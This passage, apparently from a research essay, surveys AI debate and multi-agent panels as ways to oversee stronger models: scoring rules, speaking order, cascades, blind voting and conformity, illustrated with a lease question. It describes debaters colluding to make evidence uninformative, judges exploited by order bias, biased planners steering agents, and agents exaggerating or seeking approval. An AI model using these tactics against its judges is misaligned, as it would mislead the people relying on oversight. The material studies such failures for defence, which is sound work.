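Many later experiments have instead given the debaters opposite sides. If A correctly tells the tenant yes, B has to make the best case for no. The tenant learns nothing from the debaters' disagreement, because the rules guarantee it. If B can choose its side, the tenant may learn something from its choice, but B may also just copy A.

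Whether B gains by copying depends on the judge. Suppose there are two possible answers and each debater has an even chance of winning if they give the same one. When they disagree, the judge picks the right answer with probability j. If B thinks A is right with probability p, B wins by opposing A with probability

p(1 − j) + (1 − p)j

If the judge is right 70% of the time and B is 80% sure that A's answer is right, B would win 38% of the time by opposing it and 50% by agreeing. With any judge who is right more than half the time, B should agree when it thinks A is more likely to be right than wrong, and oppose A otherwise. An agent that cared only about accuracy would do the same. The earlier lease contest gave agents more reason to differ because it rewarded no one when everyone was wrong. A debate always has a winner, so B still has a 50% chance of winning if it shares A's wrong answer,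 but then neither debater will point out the mistake to the judge.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studies a format between these two, called open debate. One debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers, and the other must argue for the opposite. The paper compares this with open consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for its preferred answer and the judge asks it questions. The debaters and advisers were Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

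When the protagonist was right, judges did slightly worse than with a single adviser who was right, but when it was wrong, they did much better than with a single adviser who was wrong, because the opponent gave them a reason to doubt it. The net effect depends on how often the protagonist is right. On questions that came without a source text or image, it was right 84% of the time, so judges had to gain 5.25 percentage points of accuracy when it was wrong to make up for each point they lost when it was right.

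When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, the protagonist was right 88% of the time, which raises the required ratio to 7.3. On questions with images, it was right 71% of the time, and the ratio falls to 2.4. In line with this pattern, judges were more accurate overall with a single adviser on the hidden-text questions, while on the other questions the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both formats.

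If the judge's decisions serve as rewards in training, more than its overall accuracy matters, because accepting a model's wrong answers teaches the model to keep giving them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that open debate is less likely than open consultancy to reinforce wrong answers in this way. They suggest letting both debaters choose freely as a next step.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model propose an answer to a programming or logic problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

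The critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of model and judge, and made almost no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers, and the gains came mostly from judges rejecting more wrong ones. In one programming problem, the proposer's code set the lower limit for totals too low, so it accepted some impossible totals. The judge had approved the code after running through the supplied examples. The critic then gave a small case in which the code would fail, and the judge worked through it and changed its verdict.

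The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In one pairing where the critic didn't help, the judge had checked the answer itself in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. In another case, a critic correctly pointed out that some code failed when the input was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection on the mistaken assumption that the code handled zero separately.

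The first answer can also shape how the judge sees the problem. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the full paper on these experiments, the judge's mistakes on the logic puzzles came mostly from adopting the proposer's way of looking at the puzzle. This is a kind of copying, and a critic can interrupt it by proposing a different view.

These critics were not trained to win, so the experiment shows what a second agent can contribute when it is free to agree. A critic trained on the judge's verdicts might choose its side differently.

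### Three ways to score the second agent

Irving and colleagues tested their idea with a game about pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels the players took turns revealing. The players were search programs, because language models of the time couldn't debate well. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures, where a win meant that it could beat every false digit.

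In 2026, researchers rebuilt this game and let the agents choose their digits. The judge saw only four of the 36 square cells that made up each picture. A named a digit and revealed two cells, and B then revealed the other two. A always wanted the judge to find A's digit likely, but B's aim depended on the scoring rule:

- **Pure critic:** B names no digit and tries to lower the probability that the judge gives to A's.
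- **Rival that names its digit at once:** B names a digit straight after A does, and may choose the same one. A's score is the probability of A's digit minus the probability of B's, and B tries to make that score as low as possible.
- **Rival that names its digit last:** The score is the same, but B names its digit only after all four cells are visible.

The researchers trained a separate judge for each rule, using the cells that the agents revealed under that rule. They measured judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's top choice was the true digit, and selection accuracy, which is how often A named the true digit. Selection accuracy matters more if A will later answer questions without a judge. The table shows both measures for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

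| Second agent | Judge accuracy, named digits hidden | Selection accuracy, named digits hidden | Judge accuracy, named digits shown | Selection accuracy, named digits shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single adviser) | 95.8% | – | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Pure critic | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Rival that names its digit at once | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Rival that names its digit last | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

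The 58.4% is below the 60.6% that a classifier reached from four random cells, so the cells revealed under this rule helped the judge no more than random ones would have. Yet A named the true digit 93.8% of the time.

To see why, suppose the picture shows a 7 and A names 7. If B names 1, it will probably lose, because the cells can't make a 7 look much like a 1. If B also names 7, A's score is the probability of 7 minus the probability of 7, which is zero whatever the cells show. So B names 7, and neither agent then gains anything by revealing a useful cell.

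A still has good reason to name the true digit. If it named 1, B could name 7 and choose cells that supported it, and A would probably lose. The possibility that B will disagree is enough to keep A's answers accurate, even when B agrees and the evidence is useless. Similarly, in the tenant's case, if A and B are free to agree and both say yes, the answer may well be right, but neither has any reason to find the break clause.

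When B names its digit last, it can't secure a draw before the cells are revealed. A has to show cells that support its own digit, and B looks for cells that could put another digit ahead. Having B name its digit last raised judge accuracy from 58.4% to 87.8%, but selection accuracy fell to 88.1%, the lowest of the three rules. The pattern was similar when A and B took turns revealing one cell each. Judge accuracy was then 85.2% and selection accuracy 86.8% when B was a pure critic, 58.6% and 88.6% when B named its digit at once, and 81.4% and 84.6% when B named it last.

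The problem disappeared when the judge could see the named digits. The judge learned to adopt A's digit almost every time, and A's digit was almost always right. The judge could trust A because its training had penalised it for accepting false digits that the cells could have exposed, so it gave A less credit for such digits. An uninformative debate does less harm if the tenant sees the agents' answers as well as the passages they quote.

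None of the three rules gave a meaningful advantage over a single adviser once the judge had learned the game. On MNIST, the adviser did at least as well. On a modified set of clothing pictures, debate raised selection accuracy from 75.5% to at most 76.2%. In a smaller test with colour photographs, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 46.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison somewhat disadvantages debate, because an agent trying to mislead the judge chose half of the evidence, while the adviser chose all four cells to support its digit.

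Debate looked much better when the judge had trained only on random cells and couldn't adapt. A single adviser could then search for cells that fooled the judge, and accuracy was only 90.4% on MNIST and 72.0% on a modified version of those pictures. Adding a pure critic raised these figures to 95.3% and 93.3%. But averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible set of four cells, without any debate, gave 93.5% and 94.7%. The critic seems mainly to have stopped the adviser from exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

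A human judge probably falls between the two. People can learn what to expect from debaters, but nobody can retrain them on thousands of debates until their weaknesses disappear. The agents debating the pictures also couldn't explain why a cell mattered, and explanation is mostly what debaters are supposed to contribute.

### The order of speaking

In guessing contests, the agent that answers last can place its guess next to a rival's. In a debate, the last speaker can reply to everything its opponent has said, and the opponent can't respond to its final point. Irving and colleagues measured how much going second helped in their digit game, and the table shows how often the honest player won.

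| Pixels revealed | Liar has to name a digit in advance | Honest player goes first | Honest player goes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |

Requiring both debaters to name their digits at the start cut the advantage of going second from 14–17 percentage points to about three. Without that requirement, the liar can switch to whichever false digit best fits the pixels revealed so far, which works best when it moves last.

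In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that the second speaker also had an advantage in debates between language models. They used 145 questions without an established answer, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated in all six possible pairs, with three turns each. The opening speaker chose its side, and the other model had to take the opposite one. Each pair then debated the question again with the other model opening. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner of each debate.

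This gave 290 debates for each pair. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them. By a standard calculation, more than 161 wins (56%) would be unlikely by chance. The second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairs, all except o3 against Gemini.

However, the opening speaker also chose which side to argue, after reading a description of the judge's persona that Carro and colleagues had written to clash with the model's own views. Openers often chose the side that would please this persona, but the actual judge was instructed to be objective and didn't play the persona. The second speaker may therefore often have received the side that the models, including the judge, already preferred.

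Other results in the same study make this more plausible. The judge favoured the same side in 86% of the debates on a given question, regardless of who argued for it. Models were more persuasive when they defended views they already held. Letting each model open once doesn't solve the problem, because if both choose the unpopular side when they open, the second speaker gets the popular side both times. Assigning sides at random would separate the effect of speaking second from the effect of defending the easier side.

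In 2024, Kenton and colleagues assigned sides to two models debating questions with known answers. They compared debates in which both models wrote their arguments at the same time with debates in which the second could read the first's argument before replying, and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. One speaker could still have had an advantage, because a judge's preference for one position helps when that side is correct and hurts when it is wrong. If the correct side speaks first half the time, a judge who is right 80% of the time when it speaks second and 60% when it speaks first is right 70% of the time overall, the same as a judge who is right 70% of the time in either order. Their judges often did favour one position, more so in debates than in the other formats.

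*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that judges strongly favored the first speaker. The correct side spoke first in half of the debates. Judges were right 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Some debates included a manipulation meant to bias the judge, but the gap was wider in the 72 debates without one, at 75% and 32%. Those two figures average 53.5%, barely better than chance. If the correct side had always spoken first, accuracy would have been 75% and debate would have appeared to work well.

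Speaking first also gave agents more influence in *When Order Matters* (2026), where the agents cooperated and no judge chose between them. In judged debates, one study found an advantage for the second speaker and another for the first, so a developer can't assume that either position is stronger. Which position is stronger may depend on the judge, the questions and how the debaters get their sides.

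Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies for a speaking order that favors one side. The debaters could speak at the same time, or hold two debates and swap places in the second. A judge who gives scores could also add points to the disadvantaged side, as in the board game Go.

A judge's preference for the first or second speaker also changes which side B should choose. If the judge is right 63% of the time when the correct side speaks first and 41% when it speaks second, B wins 37% of the time by opposing a right answer from A and 41% by opposing a wrong one. If B has an even chance of winning when it gives the same answer as A, it should always agree, whatever it believes. If the judge strongly favours the second speaker, B should always oppose A. In both cases, the tenant learns nothing about the lease from B's choice of side.

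This depends on how the judge treats matching answers. If the judge also favors the first speaker when the answers match, B wins only 39% of those debates, and the original rule applies again. B should then agree only when it thinks A is more likely to be right than wrong.

### Holding evidence back

Speaking second can be an advantage even if the judge reasons perfectly. *The Order of Presentation in Trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2021) analyses a trial in which two sides present evidence in turn. Both have access to the same evidence, which they can hide but not invent. The judge wants the right verdict, while each side only wants to win.

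Their main example has four possible situations. The probabilities here are illustrative.

| Documents that exist | Truth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Innocent | 10% |
| 2 | Innocent | 30% |
| 1 and 2 | Innocent | 30% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Guilty | 30% |

Document 3 proves guilt, and the judge convicts if guilt is more than 60% likely. If the defendant presents first, a guilty defendant can show document 1 alone, and the prosecutor can then add nothing. An innocent defendant who has only document 1 must also show it. The judge can't tell these cases apart and convicts in both, because guilt is three times as likely as innocence. The guilty defendant can't avoid conviction by also showing document 2, because the prosecutor would then produce document 3. The prosecutor therefore gets an innocent defendant convicted too, by holding back document 3 when the defendant is guilty.

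If the prosecutor presents first, this strategy fails. Suppose all three documents exist and the prosecutor shows only document 1. The defendant can reply with document 2, and the case then looks like the one in which only documents 1 and 2 exist and the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor therefore has to show document 3. The judge can then tell all four situations apart and always reaches the right verdict.

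Each side may therefore prefer to go second, the prosecutor because it may gain a wrongful conviction and the defendant because it avoids one. D'Agostino and Seidmann prove that in trials of this kind neither side can prefer to go first, although the order sometimes makes no difference. The judge may also have a preference, and in this example would want the prosecutor to go first.

Two agents that have read the same lease are in a similar position if a program checks their quotations, as one did for some of Kenton and colleagues' questions. Judges in the study of cognitive biases favoured the first speaker, which the theorem can't explain unless its assumptions fail there. The debaters may have had different evidence or made claims that nobody could check, or the judges may have given too much weight to what they read first.

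Going first can be better when the two sides have different evidence. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2020), in *The First and Last Word in Debates*, give examples in which going first commits a side to evidence it can't adjust to its opponent's. A side that goes second will present whatever evidence helps most after seeing its opponent's. The judge expects this, and may therefore find the same evidence less convincing in other cases. The commitment of going first can avoid this problem and make a side's evidence more convincing overall. This could apply to two agents that searched different sources before debating, so either might do better by speaking first.

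## Choosing an order when the answers must be trusted

Five agents have told the tenant that the lease allows moving out after six months. Each agent reads leases correctly two times in three. If they answered without seeing each other's answers and their errors are independent, each yes doubles the odds that the lease allows it, and five give odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. If they answered in sequence and the last three only followed the first two, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. The tenant sees the same five answers either way, so the tenant needs to know how the program collected them.

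### Reading a tally

In a chain, an answer adds evidence only if the agent would have answered differently after reading the lease differently. Once one answer leads by two, agents of equal accuracy will give the same answer however they read the lease, so the tenant should not count later answers as further evidence.

When one agent disagrees, its place in the chain matters. If five agents answer blind and four say yes, yes has a lead of three, and the odds are 8 to 1 in its favor. In a chain that begins with the no, the second agent's yes cancels it and the next two yes answers build a lead of two. The fifth adds no evidence, so the odds are 4 to 1. If the no comes after four yes answers, then under the theory an agent of ordinary accuracy would not have given it. Either that agent has much stronger evidence or it doesn't weigh earlier answers as the theory assumes, so the tenant should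 read its reasons before counting the answers.

Shared errors lower the odds even when judges answer blind. Kohli measured an error correlation of 0.391, at which five blind judges count as 1.95 independent votes. As a rough guide, doubling the odds once for each effective vote gives about 4 to 1, no better than the chain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports lower correlations, between 0.13 and 0.28 across 68 groups of judges, which would put the odds after five yes answers somewhere between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1. Its main panel of ten judges counted as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

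Kohli's data also show how reliable the judges were when they agreed. All nine were right on 290 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51, though on some of those 51 they chose different wrong labels. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item, on average. When all nine chose the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, or odds of about 10 to 1. For nine independent judges of the same accuracy, the odds would have been more than 800 to 1.

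Adding judges of the same kind helps little. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops and estimates that they amounted to 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than any single judge. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt.

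Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed the same six of 46 hard science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it, but the sample is too small to show how common this is. An operator can check for such overlap by giving candidate models questions with known answers and comparing their mistakes as well as their scores.

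### Who should speak first

When agents have to answer in turn, one old rule is to have the least expert start. According to the Talmud, the lesser judges of ancient Judea's high court, the Sanhedrin, gave their opinions first in capital cases. Ottaviani and Sørensen tested this rule in a 2001 model of experts who want to look well informed.

Such an expert is credible if it would still report an unpopular reading. It stays credible only while the lead is no larger than its strength, which is the log-odds that its reading is right. The first expert to speak can therefore stop weaker experts from reporting readings that disagree with its own, but stronger experts remain free to disagree.

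Their example with four experts shows why the rule can fail. The strengths below are in base 2, as in the earlier lease calculations.

| Agent | Chance of being right | Odds of being right | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/8 | 5 to 3 | 0.74 |
| B | 9/14 | 9 to 5 | 0.85 |
| C | 25/34 | 25 to 9 | 1.47 |
| D | 5/6 | 5 to 1 | 2.32 |

Suppose A, B and C read the lease as a yes and D reads it as a no. Together, the four readings give 0.74 + 0.85 + 1.47 − 2.32 = 0.74, or odds of 5 to 3 in favour of yes. The next table shows how the public log-odds change under the traditional order, from weakest to strongest, and under an order that swaps the last two agents.

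| Turn | Order A, B, C, D | Public log-odds | Order A, B, D, C | Public log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A says yes | 0.74 | A says yes | 0.74 |
| 2 | B says yes | 1.58 | B says yes | 1.58 |
| 3 | C says yes, but would have done so anyway | 1.58 | D says no | −0.74 |
| 4 | D says no | −0.74 | C says yes, and is credible | 0.74 |

In the traditional order, A and B have a lead of 1.58 when C speaks, slightly more than C's strength of 1.47, so C's answer reveals nothing about its own reading. D then overturns the lead, and the panel wrongly settles on no. If D speaks third, its no brings the log-odds close enough to zero for C's reading to decide the answer. If D had agreed with A and B, C would have had nothing useful to add.

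The traditional order wastes the readings of A, B and C in every case, because D can overturn any lead they build and the final decision always matches D's reading. The panel is therefore right 83.3% of the time, the same as D alone. Moving C to the end raises this to 85.3%. A blind vote in which D's answer breaks ties also reaches 85.3%, and nobody has to work out an order.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's example suggests a modified rule that orders the agents from weakest to strongest but moves any agent that might not be credible to the end. This rule leads to the best decision if it moves only one agent. However, if D were weaker than A and B combined, the order A, B, D, C would fail and C, D, B, A would work. The operator therefore has to know how accurate each agent is on this kind of question, and benchmark scores are only a rough guide.

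The agents also have to know how accurate the others are. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models by showing them an answer from a peer with an invented description. Describing the peer as having a strong track record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds that a model would choose the peer's answer over its own earlier one by 1.8 to 6.7. Calling the peer a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public multiplied those odds by 1.0 to 2.2. So telling agents about one another's accuracy affects whom they follow, although the test doesn't show that they give it the right weight.

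### Panels that no order can fix

With four experts, some order always leads to the best decision, but with five or more there may be no such order. If the agents are so similar that any three together outweigh any two, the rest will copy the first two answers when those match, even if the other three all read the lease the other way. Choosing each speaker based on the answers so far doesn't help. Copies of one model, or models with similar scores, are likely to form such a panel. For five agents who are each right two times in three, the loss in accuracy compared with a blind vote is a modest 1.6 percentage points.

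Making one member stronger can even make a panel worse. In another of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, agents A to E have strengths of about 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the best order is D, E, B, C, A. Suppose D says no, and E and B say yes. The lead for yes is then just under 5, so C, with a strength of 5, can still say no, and A can follow.

If A and B become slightly more accurate, the lead is just above 5, and neither C nor A would report a no. If both read the lease as a no, the panel says yes even though the evidence favours no by 15 to 11. No other order makes up for the loss. Since improving both agents does harm, improving them one at a time must do harm in at least one of the two steps.

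Ottaviani and Sørensen also prove that a single expert is better than any panel with the same total strength. For example, two agents who are each right two times in three have the combined strength of one agent who is right 80% of the time. But the pair is right only two times in three, because its members either agree or cancel out. An operator who can buy accuracy at a price proportional to strength should therefore buy one better agent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, in which the best model beat a vote of 15, similarly recommends better individual models, or giving models source material to rely on, over seeking consensus.

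### When asking in turn is better

Blind elicitation works best in this model when the question starts at even odds. If one answer is already more likely, weaker agents may choose it regardless of what they read. Suppose similar leases allow early departure twice as often as not, so yes starts at 2 to 1. A's reading is right 9 times in 14, and B's is right 3 times in 4. If A answers blind, it always says yes, because its reading can't outweigh the starting odds. The decision then depends on B and is right 75% of the time.

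If B answers first and says no, the odds move to 3 to 2 against yes, and A's reading can then change the decision. If B says yes, A's reading wouldn't change it. Putting B first raises accuracy to 76.8%. For such cases, Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest letting a few experts speak openly until opinion is nearly balanced, then asking the rest blind. With AI agents, the program could instead ask A what the lease says, leaving aside the starting odds, but this depends on A following the instruction.

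Asking in turn may also help when one agent's information makes another's more useful. One agent might notice that the tenant can leave on the "Break Date", and another might find the term defined in a schedule at the back. Neither agent has a complete answer alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen expected this kind of information to favour open debate over secret voting, but their model doesn't include it. They did show that asking in turn helps in the earlier case where experts know their own ability.

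### Blind answers first, then discussion

An operator can collect blind answers and then let the agents read one another's work. This preserves the original evidence and still gives agents a chance to correct mistakes. The main drawback is the extra text. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the small model Qwen3-8B. On mathematics, a blind majority vote averaged 65.2% and used about 4,500 tokens (words or word fragments) per question, while debate averaged 65.3% and used 33,500. On other questions, debate scored 65.5%, below the vote's 68.2%, and used about eight times as many tokens.

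Batra and colleagues found small gains from discussion. After three rounds, the majority answer was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the first blind vote for two models. The third model gained 0.5 points, which could be chance. But after discussion, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than when they reconsidered alone. Among groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous, 73% to 83% adopted the original majority's answer.

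Longer discussion removed nearly all of the agents' independence. On questions where they had initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. The agents were copies of small models, and the forecasting panels suggest that different models gain somewhat more from reading each other. Still, the tenant should keep the blind tally and count the final agreement as a single additional opinion.

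If the blind tally and the discussion disagree, the tenant should look at what changed the agents' minds. In an example from *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), two of four models first gave the right answer to a puzzle, but discussion overturned it. A vote on the first answers would have tied, but the user would at least have seen that the models disagreed.

The wording of the discussion prompt can also affect accuracy. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026), agents answered without seeing one another's answers, then revised twice. Some versions of the instructions said that the agents liked one another, trusted one another or were open to one another's influence. On questions with known answers, groups with wholly positive relations were usually less accurate than groups whose instructions didn't mention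 relations. Some of the positive groups agreed more often, but were wrong more often when they agreed. Shen and colleagues recommend leaving out such descriptions when accuracy is the goal.

### Asking only the first few blind

A compromise that uses fewer resources is to have the first few agents answer without seeing each other's answers, then let the rest see all earlier answers. The economist Daniel Sgroi studied this idea in 2002. The table shows how often the majority would be right if each agent's reading is right two times in three, errors are independent and later agents weigh the answers correctly.

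| Arrangement | 9 agents | 101 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a chain | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| First three blind | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| First five blind | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Everyone blind | 85.5% | over 99.9% |

Five blind answers recover most of what the chain loses when there are nine agents, but little of it when there are 101. In the longer chain, a cascade still starts soon after the blind group unless that group was almost evenly divided. In a market, the early customers are worse off because they have to choose without help. An AI agent's early mistake doesn't harm the tenant unless the tenant acts on it, so an operator has less reason to keep the blind group small.

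### Changing the order to test it

An operator can also run a panel again in a different order. Suppose that, of five equally accurate agents, three would answer no from their own reading of the lease and two would answer yes. In 12 of the 120 possible orders, the two who favor yes go first, the other three copy them, and the panel unanimously says yes. Running any of those orders in reverse would produce a unanimous no, and the tenant would see that the answer depends on the order. The second run doubles the number of calls, and it can't reveal an error that all five agents share. A single blind round would have shown the three-to-two split with half as many calls, so repeated orders are mainly useful when later agents have to build on earlier work.

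Even when agents write their answers without seeing each other's, the order in which they later read them can affect accuracy. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that placing the correct answers last raised accuracy by 22.8% for a small Qwen model on two reasoning tests, and by 3.2% to 4.0% for GPT-4o mini. An operator doesn't know which answers are correct, so the researchers also tried placing the most widely shared answer last. This brought smaller gains, such as 8.8% for the small Qwen model on a logic test. Because this method gives the majority extra weight, it should help only where the majority is usually right. Random and fixed orders were about equally accurate, but random orders left more disagreement. Shuffling the answers therefore seems to be an easy precaution for an operator who doesn't want position to strengthen the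 majority.

Random order can also help when some sources may be biased. *Sequential Expert Consultation* (Le Quement, Rivas and Kawamura, 2024) studies a shopper who reads product reviews one at a time, some of them fake. The shopper keeps reading while every review gives the top rating and stops at the first lower one, because only honest reviewers give lower ratings. A fake reviewer who expects an honest, damning review next may therefore be tempted to post the second-highest rating, so that the shopper stops there. A well-chosen random order reduces this temptation and lets honest reviewers give more detailed ratings.

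Showing the most trustworthy reviews first is therefore not always best, and removing likely fakes can leave the shopper less informed. This result assumes that reviewers know the ordering rule and plan around it, so it matters more for agents that work for a seller than for agents that just make mistakes.

### Working out the answer before reading others

Operators can also try to make agents harder to mislead, but this usually makes them harder to correct too. Hussain and Nielbo tested this on the models in their conformity experiment. They measured resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when its peers are unanimously wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are unanimously right. The table shows how three kinds of instruction changed each rate, in percentage points.

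| Instruction | Questions | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, the strongest earlier method | Broad exams | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Decide on the merits and change only for a reason you can name | Broad exams | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reason step by step before answering | Exam subjects with answers a model can work out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reason step by step before answering | Exam subjects that rely on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |
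| Reason step by step before answering | Hard science | +4.7 | −10.0 |

Reflection lowers receptivity by almost two points for each point it adds to resistance. It therefore helps only if the agent is right when the group is wrong nearly twice as often as the reverse. If their errors are independent, the agent's odds of being right must be nearly twice the group's. For example, if the group is right two times in three, the agent would have to be right about 80% of the time. An instruction to reflect could suit one strong model among weak ones, but it would do harm in a panel of equally accurate models.

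Reasoning improved both rates where the models could work out the answer, because it gave them evidence that didn't come from their peers. A model could in principle derive the answers to the hard science questions, but these models seldom succeeded, and a wrong derivation doesn't protect them. Hussain and Nielbo expect searching for information or using a tool to help in more cases, but they haven't tested this.

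They also advise having agents work out an answer before seeing their peers' answers, although the models in their experiment could see those answers while reasoning. Batra and colleagues' results support this advice. They made agents answer right after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. Depending on the model, 49% to 65% of the answer changes in debates had already happened by then, compared with 13% to 35% when agents reconsidered alone. An agent that reasons after reading may therefore be defending a choice it has already made.

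Wu and colleagues apply this advice by prompting agents to work out the problem again before considering other answers, within a trained system that also chooses which peers each agent reads. On a set of mathematics problems, a lone agent with the right answer switched to a wrong majority answer 18% of the time, compared with 51% in ordinary debate. Agents that were wrong accepted a correct majority answer 83% of the time, compared with 74% in ordinary debate.

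The system therefore avoided the usual trade-off, but Wu and colleagues didn't test the instruction by itself. When they removed parts of the system one at a time, the choice of peers mattered most. On mathematics, the system used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate, but more than twice as many as a blind vote.

### Buying better evidence for some agents

An operator can also decide how much each agent knows. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when a planner should spend resources to make the next agent's private signal more accurate. When the public belief is near even odds, the planner should provide a perfect signal if it has the resources. When that belief is already strong, the planner should spend nothing. In between, it should make the signal just accurate enough for the agent's choice to reveal it.

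After two yes answers from agents who are right two times in three, the public belief in yes is 80%, and a third agent with the same accuracy would copy them. If a search tool or more time to reason makes that agent right 80% of the time, its answer adds information again. A no brings the odds back to even, and a yes raises them to 16 to 1. After a yes, the next agent would need to be right 94% of the time for its answer to add information, and at some point the extra accuracy isn't worth the additional searching or reasoning. A planner that considers only the next agent stops investing in accuracy too soon, because it ignores what later agents would learn.

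The same control is dangerous if the planner wants a particular answer. Once opinion favours that answer, the planner can make signals slightly less accurate than the public belief, so that agents ignore them. Arghal and colleagues simulated this with language models deciding whether to buy a car. When the car was bad, biased planners reduced the buyers' welfare by 40% to 50%, even though they weren't allowed to lie or hide what they were doing. A landlord's program that decided which pages of the lease each agent read would have similar power over the tenant.

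### How the reward changes the choice

Blind elicitation stops agents from copying one another, but it doesn't stop them from exaggerating to win a prize. In the growth contest, blind agents reported 3.24% when they believed 3%.

On a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds, a blind agent can't tell which answer more of the others will choose. Suppose three such agents compete for a single prize, awarded at random among those with the right answer. If each agent reads the right answer two times in three and the other two report honestly, an agent wins 32% of the time by reporting what it read and 16% by reporting the opposite. At 55% accuracy, the figures are 30% and 25%, so honesty is still the better strategy. In a chain with 55% accuracy, the third agent would contradict two matching answers whatever it had read. Blind answers are therefore much safer for a contest of this kind.

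When competing experts answer in turn, one who sees a run of matching answers is tempted to disagree, hoping to overtake all the others at once by being right. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that an operator could use this incentive to break a cascade. But they warn that early speakers might also misreport their evidence to damage the reputation of the best expert after them.

A speaker with a known, moderate bias can break a cascade more predictably. After two no answers, a neutral C says no however it reads the lease. If C leans slightly towards the tenant's side, its answer may match its own reading, which makes the answer informative. If the bias is too strong, C always says yes and its answer is again uninformative.

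Changing the reward is usually simpler. If the operator scores each agent separately for accuracy, as with the quadratic score described earlier, a blind agent gains nothing by exaggerating. Agents rewarded for the tenant's approval are harder to fix. Hiding the other answers stops them from copying, but they can still give the answer that looks most obvious or that the tenant seems to want. The program can at least avoid mentioning the tenant's hopes when it asks the question. For debaters, the operator also has to choose a scoring rule that gives the second agent a reason to look for useful evidence.

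Operators often use models that other companies trained, so they may not know which rewards shaped the models' behavior. They can remove any mention of a contest from the prompt, but the models may still tend to seek approval or try to stand out. Operators could test the agents blind on questions with known answers to see whether their forecasts are too bold or too cautious, then correct for this before combining the forecasts.
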